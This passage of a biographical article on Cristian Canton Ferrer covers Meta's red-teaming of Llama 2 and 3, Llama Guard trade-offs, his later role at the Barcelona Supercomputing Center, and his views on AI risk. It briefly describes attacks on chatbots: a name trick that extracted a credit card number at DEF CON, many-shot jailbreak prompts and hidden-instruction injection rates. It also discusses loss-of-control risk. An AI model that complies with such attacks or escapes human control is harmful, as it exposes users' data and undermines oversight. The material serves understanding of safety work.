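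Touvron and colleagues tracked progress with γ, the average number of prompts per person per hour that got a violating answer. For the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, γ fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. At those rates, ten people attacking the model for two hours would have found about 36 successful prompts at the start and nine at the end.

A fall of three quarters is encouraging, but γ depends on the testers as well as the model. It can drop because they run out of ideas or rise because they get better at attacking. Touvron and colleagues don't give the number of testers in each round or the figures for the larger models.

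They also report that each new version refused, on average, 90% of the prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from the previous one. Since Meta used data from the attacks for training, part of that result may only show that the model had learned to refuse those particular attacks.

Meta held back the version with 34 billion parameters because it hadn't had time to red team it enough. But it published the base models, which had none of this safety training, and left developers to add their own.

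### DEF CON

In August 2023, a month after Llama 2 came out, Meta and other companies let the public attack their chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,000 people took part in 50-minute sessions over three days, according to *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public. Participants earned 20 points for getting a chatbot to make a false claim about a historical figure and 50 for getting a biased answer. One student got a credit card number by telling a chatbot that his name was the number on file and then asking what his name was. NPR counted eight chatbots, while CyberScoop lists nine companies that supplied models.

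Canton told NPR that the data would help the companies answer "what are the failure modes?", including the ones they did not expect. That was a sensible hope, because members of a company's red team know its models well and tend to share habits, so a crowd of strangers will phrase things in ways the team would not think to try.

However, a contest like this only finds weaknesses that someone can trigger by typing. Fortune (2023) reported on a book by Hyrum Anderson and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who had attacked AI systems together at Microsoft. They called the state of AI security "pitiable". They surveyed more than 80 organisations, and the vast majority had no plan for dealing with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad material in a model's training data.

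### The 2023 reorganisation

On November 18, 2023, Meta confirmed a report by The Information that it was breaking up its Responsible AI team. Most members would move to the generative AI division and some to AI infrastructure, according to *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023), a Reuters story in The Financial Express. A spokesperson said the change would bring the staff closer to core product development, that they would keep working on responsible AI across the company, and that Meta would continue to invest in it.

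The move fitted a pattern at Meta, which had already announced a decentralised structure for its AI organisation (Meta, 2022). A few months later, it closed a different team that looked for ethical problems in its products, as Fortune's *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (2022) reported.

Meta's argument has some merit, since someone who works next to the people training a model can fix a problem early, while a central team may only hear about it just before the release. But the staff now belonged to the divisions whose products they were supposed to question, which makes it harder to insist on a delay, and Meta didn't address this in its statement.

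Canton seems to have kept his title, since accounts of his career don't mention a change. BSC says he led responsible AI from 2021 until he left Meta in 2025, and doesn't mention the reorganisation. According to an undated speaker biography from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, his role had recently grown to cover all of responsible AI for generative AI.

Others had similar jobs. Alao returned from Google to run trust and safety for generative AI, including the Llama models, and Credo AI's *Ella Irwin* lists Irwin as Meta's head of AI safety. It is unclear how the three divided the work, or how many people Canton still led.

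### What changed with Llama 3

The safety work itself continued. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) lists Canton Ferrer as a core contributor, meaning he worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of the project. Arcaute and Alao are listed as contributors, meaning they worked on it for at least a fifth. The list doesn't show what each person worked on.

This time, Meta treated false refusals, where a model refuses a harmless request, as one of its two main safety measures. It reported their rate alongside the rate of rule violations, so a model could no longer score well just by refusing a lot. Meta also tested in languages other than English, because safety training in English didn't carry over well to them.

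Llama 3's ability to handle long prompts created another new problem. An attacker can fill a prompt with invented exchanges in which the model answers harmful questions, then add a real harmful question. Meta trained the model on examples of safe responses to such prompts, and says this effectively neutralised the attack even with 256 invented exchanges.

Developers could also add Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that checks users' prompts, the model's answers or both. Earlier versions of Llama Guard belonged to Purple Llama, a set of safety tools that Meta launched in 2023, but neither BSC nor UPF mentions Purple Llama in describing Canton's work. These are the changes it made in English, compared with the largest Llama 3 model on its own:

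| What Llama Guard 3 checks | Rule violations | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | −76% | +95% |
| Answers only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

Checking only the answers seems to be the best trade-off, since it removes almost as many violations as checking only the prompts and adds about a quarter as many false refusals. The percentages are relative, so a model that wrongly refused 20 in 1,000 harmless requests without the filter would refuse 25 with the answers checked and about 40 with both prompts and answers checked. Developers could also turn the filter on for only some kinds of harm.

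Grattafiori and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3 would help someone plan a chemical or biological attack. Teams of two spent six hours on a fictitious plan, some with only the internet and some with Llama 3 as well. Experts scored the results, which did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Results on other tests were worse. Attacks that hid instructions in text given to the largest model succeeded 21.7% of the time. The model also complied with 10.4% of requests to run malicious code, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

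Meta reorganised its AI teams again in late May 2025, into a products group and a unit called AGI Foundations. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported the change days before BSC announced Canton's appointment. Meta introduced its current most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October 2026. Its safety researchers have also worked in a newer group called Meta Superintelligence Labs Trust, according to Aspen Digital's *Diego Garcia-Olano*.

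## The Barcelona Supercomputing Center and his public views on AI risk

On June 2, 2025, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center announced that Canton would be its new associate director. He succeeded Josep M. Martorell, who had held the post since 2016, and serves under the centre's director, Mateo Valero. After more than 15 years at large companies, Canton returned to the city where he had earned his doctorate.

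BSC's main machine is MareNostrum 5, one of the most powerful supercomputers in Europe. Under Martorell and Valero, the centre had tripled its staff to over 1,300, created 14 spin-off companies and installed MareNostrum 4 and 5. When it announced Canton's appointment, more than 320 of its researchers were working on AI in fields including medicine, finance and climate. That August it was running 450 scientific projects, over 150 of them in AI, according to a BSC statement in AIwire's *BSC to Begin Search for New AI Institute Director* (2025).

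### What he wanted to change

In an interview with the Catalan newspaper ARA, published on June 7, 2025, Canton said he wanted to turn BSC into an AI centre. He thought its AI work was too fragmented, with some people using AI to design chips and others using it to address climate change, which could lead to inefficiency and duplicated effort. He expected that fixing this would require "conceptual and cultural changes" and gave no timetable beyond "as soon as possible".

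Some of that fragmentation is hard to avoid, because a climate model and a chip need different data and experts. The groups can share more of the engineering, such as how to train a large model on thousands of processors at once. Canton didn't say how much he wanted to merge and set no public target, so there is no good way to judge his progress.

He also wanted to bring over the American habit of setting ambitious goals and then finding ways to reach them, though not all of it, since he doubted it would work completely at BSC. He hoped for more partnerships with companies. And he wanted Catalonia to become a place that researchers had no reason to leave. He said he had left for the United States in 2009 only because the opportunity was there. (UPF has him starting at Vicon, in Oxford, that year. Either he was shortening the story or something went missing in the English version of the interview.)

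### Canton's job and Diego Perino's

On May 27, 2025, six days before it announced Canton's appointment, BSC named Ricardo Baeza-Yates the first director of a new AI Institute that would bring its AI researchers together (Barcelona Supercomputing Center, *Researcher Ricardo Baeza-Yates to lead the new BSC AI Institute*, 2025). ARA's *The BSC creates a specialized institute to transfer and aggregate AI advances* credits Canton with announcing the institute, but he can't have been the first to do so. It adds that the institute would serve life sciences, earth sciences, computer science and engineering.

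Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an expert on responsible AI and algorithmic bias, was to set up the institute and run it day to day. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *L'investigador Ricardo Baeza-Yates, director del nou BSC AI Institute*, he would also encourage the 320 AI researchers to collaborate across groups and help run the AI Factory, a service for companies. These duties overlap heavily with what Canton told ARA he had come to do.

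Baeza-Yates left on August 31, 2025, after about three months. BSC attributed the departure to "unfulfilled mutual expectations", AIwire reported, but didn't explain what either side had expected. It said the next director would draw up the centre's AI innovation strategy.

Diego Perino now has that job. His MWC Barcelona conference biography describes him as leading work on AI research, innovation and technology transfer. Canton's post covers the whole centre. His 2026 speaker page for the New European Bauhaus, an EU initiative, gives his title as associate director and says he oversees the deployment of MareNostrum 5 and the centre's transformation into an "AI-driven hub". BSC had installed MareNostrum 5 before he came, so "deployment" may refer to the upgrade now under way. Canton's biography for 4YFN, a startup event, adds technological sovereignty and international collaboration to his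 concerns.

The press sometimes mixes up Canton's and Perino's jobs. In September 2026, the newspaper elDiario.es called Canton the person responsible for AI research at the centre, which sounds more like Perino's role. Neither man's biography says who makes the final decisions on AI projects or whether Perino reports to Canton.

### The AI Factory and the upgrade

The AI Factory belongs to a network of European centres that give companies time on public supercomputers, along with training and advice. BSC's opened in April 2025, shortly before Canton's appointment. It had delivered more than 800 services by October 2026, according to *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups* (Rojas, 2026). Rojas doesn't define a "service", which could be anything from a training session to months of computing, so the total is hard to interpret.

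In October 2026 the factory's programme for startups moved from a pilot to full operation. It is meant to give 100 companies 14 weeks of mentoring and access to MareNostrum 5, according to Catalan News' *Barcelona Supercomputing Center launches AI accelerator for 100 startups* (2026). Qatium, a company from the pilot, used MareNostrum 5 to train models for managing water networks. More than 250 utilities in 16 countries already use its platform. This is the kind of technology transfer Canton had said he wanted, though Rojas doesn't mention him and the project had begun without him.

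MareNostrum 5 is getting a €129 million upgrade for AI. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is paying half and has signed the contract with a Fujitsu subsidiary and Telefónica, according to digital.gob.es' *Awarded the extension of the supercomputer PaulNostrum 5* (2026), a Spanish government page that mistranslates the machine's name. BSC is also due to become a public foundation with more autonomy and the ability to commercialise its research, as Barna News' *Barcelona Supercomputing to Become Public Foundation* (2026) reported in November.

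### "Otherwise, we are doomed"

Since joining BSC, Canton seems to have given more talks and interviews than he has published papers. His most alarming public remark from this period is about the supply of chips. At a conference in Brussels in early 2026, he argued that European science must stop depending on powers it can't control. "Otherwise, we are doomed," he said. Science|Business' *Associate director at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center says alternatives needed* dates the speech to January 5, but the organiser's event page, also from Science|Business, gives February 5, which is more likely to be right.

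His argument starts with the fact that BSC has to replace its computers every five years. It needs GPUs (chips that do many calculations at once) for AI, and most of those come from the American company Nvidia. Because there is no European alternative, BSC negotiates "with zero advantage" and pays the price the supplier sets. If a political crisis cut off the supply, BSC's machines would soon be obsolete.

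BSC plans to rebuild MareNostrum in 2029, and Canton said that a "non-negligible" part of the technology must be designed in Europe. He admitted that the resulting chips might not be the fastest. In that case, BSC's scientists would have a slower machine than they could have bought, so that European engineers could gain experience and perhaps become competitive in ten years.

One centre that buys a computer every five years is a small customer for a chip industry, so the EU's planned "gigafactories" matter. These huge clusters of GPUs have €20 billion in funding, about 150 times the budget of the MareNostrum 5 upgrade. Canton complained that European technology is only a recommendation for them. He called the current policies "baby steps" and urged more "aggressive" ones.

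Fabio Venuti, a manager at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, agreed about the danger but was less hopeful. "There is not much we can do," he told the same conference. His centre was trying to keep its systems flexible enough to run on whatever chips it could get.

Canton's plan also has a gap. He told ARA he wanted sovereignty over chip manufacturing, but the condition for 2029 concerns design. A company can design a chip in Barcelona and still depend on a factory in Taiwan to make it. BSC is also becoming more dependent on Nvidia, at least for now. Its AI Factory runs on Nvidia hardware, and according to Rojas, the extension of MareNostrum 5 will too. Startups can now reach some of the AI Factory's services through Nvidia's website.

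### "It is not going to kill us all"

On September 15, 2026, elDiario.es published an interview with Canton under the headline "No nos va a matar a todos" ("It is not going to kill us all"). In the introduction to *Cristian Canton, ingeniero y exjefe de IA en Meta*, del Castillo (2026) quotes him as saying that "the real risk is in the misuse" of the technology by "actors with bad intentions". Canton also says that "it was too premature to say that", but the introduction doesn't specify what "that" refers to. The headline calls him the former head of AI at Meta, but he led only responsible AI there.

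Canton's interview appeared during a public scare about AI. Díaz (2026), writing on September 26 in *Gary Rivlin (Pulitzer): “Lo que más me aterra son los humanos”*, described two weeks of panic over a possible "AI apocalypse". Rivlin, a journalist, took a similar view to Canton's, saying that the people who use AI frightened him most. The day after Canton's interview came out, Perino said "We are not close to a catastrophe" caused by AI (Europa Press, *Diego Perino (Barcelona Supercomputing Center): "No estamos cerca de una catástrofe"*, 2026). Perino's claim is weaker than Canton's because it leaves open the possibility of a catastrophe in the more distant future.

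Canton's emphasis on misuse fits his career. He spent most of it working against people who post banned material, forge videos or attack AI systems, and he had already warned about misuse in 2020. But he has also worked on harms that nobody intended, such as deepfake detectors that did worse on dark skin and ad auctions that showed housing ads mostly to one group. By "the real risk", he may well have meant only that misuse is a more realistic danger than extinction. If he meant that misuse is the only serious risk, his own work at Meta is evidence against that claim.

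Many people who build AI systems are more worried than he is. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Two days before Canton's interview, Amodei said that the dangers were real and that many in the industry had lied about them, as Cooperativa.cl's *CEO de Anthropic* (2026) reported. He wanted more regulation, independent evaluations and oversight by democratic governments, according to CNN Chile's *CEO de Anthropic pide supervisión estatal de la IA*. The case for pacing doesn't depend on bad users, because if AI systems can build their successors faster than people can test them, a dangerous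 flaw could get through by accident.

The main disagreement is over whether AI could do enormous harm without anyone wanting it to. If it can't, the sensible measures are the ones Canton knows best, such as filters on prompts and answers, red teams, and keeping dangerous capabilities away from criminals. Those measures would still be useful if it can, but they don't address harm that comes from the system itself, and the speed of development would then matter a great deal.

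At Facebook, Canton ranked attacks by multiplying severity by likelihood. Under that method, it is hard to dismiss a loss of human control over AI just because it is improbable. Suppose there is a one in ten chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people, and a one in 100,000 chance that an AI system out of human control kills all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 100 for the attack and 80,000 for the loss of control. These figures are invented, and anyone can make a remote danger look urgent by multiplying a guess by a big enough number. Still, by this method he could leave loss of control off the list only if he thought the chance was extremely small, not just low.

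The two sides have some common ground. Amodei doesn't want a complete ban on AI, and Canton doesn't oppose regulation. When ARA suggested to him in 2025 that Europe had fallen behind, Canton praised the EU's rules, which he thought would allow "responsible and inclusive AI", and said that taking a little longer to do it right was "the way to do it". He was defending Europe's slower pace, not asking every leading company to slow down together. Agreement is easier on independent evaluations, since they resemble the testing Canton organised at Facebook, except that outsiders do it.

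In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, AI chief at Canton Ferrer's former employer, Meta, warned that people should not accept control of society passing to AI (Ramírez, 2026, *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos*). Societies could give up that control gradually because it is convenient, without any criminal being involved or any system breaking its rules. A defence against "actors with bad intentions" would do little to prevent this.
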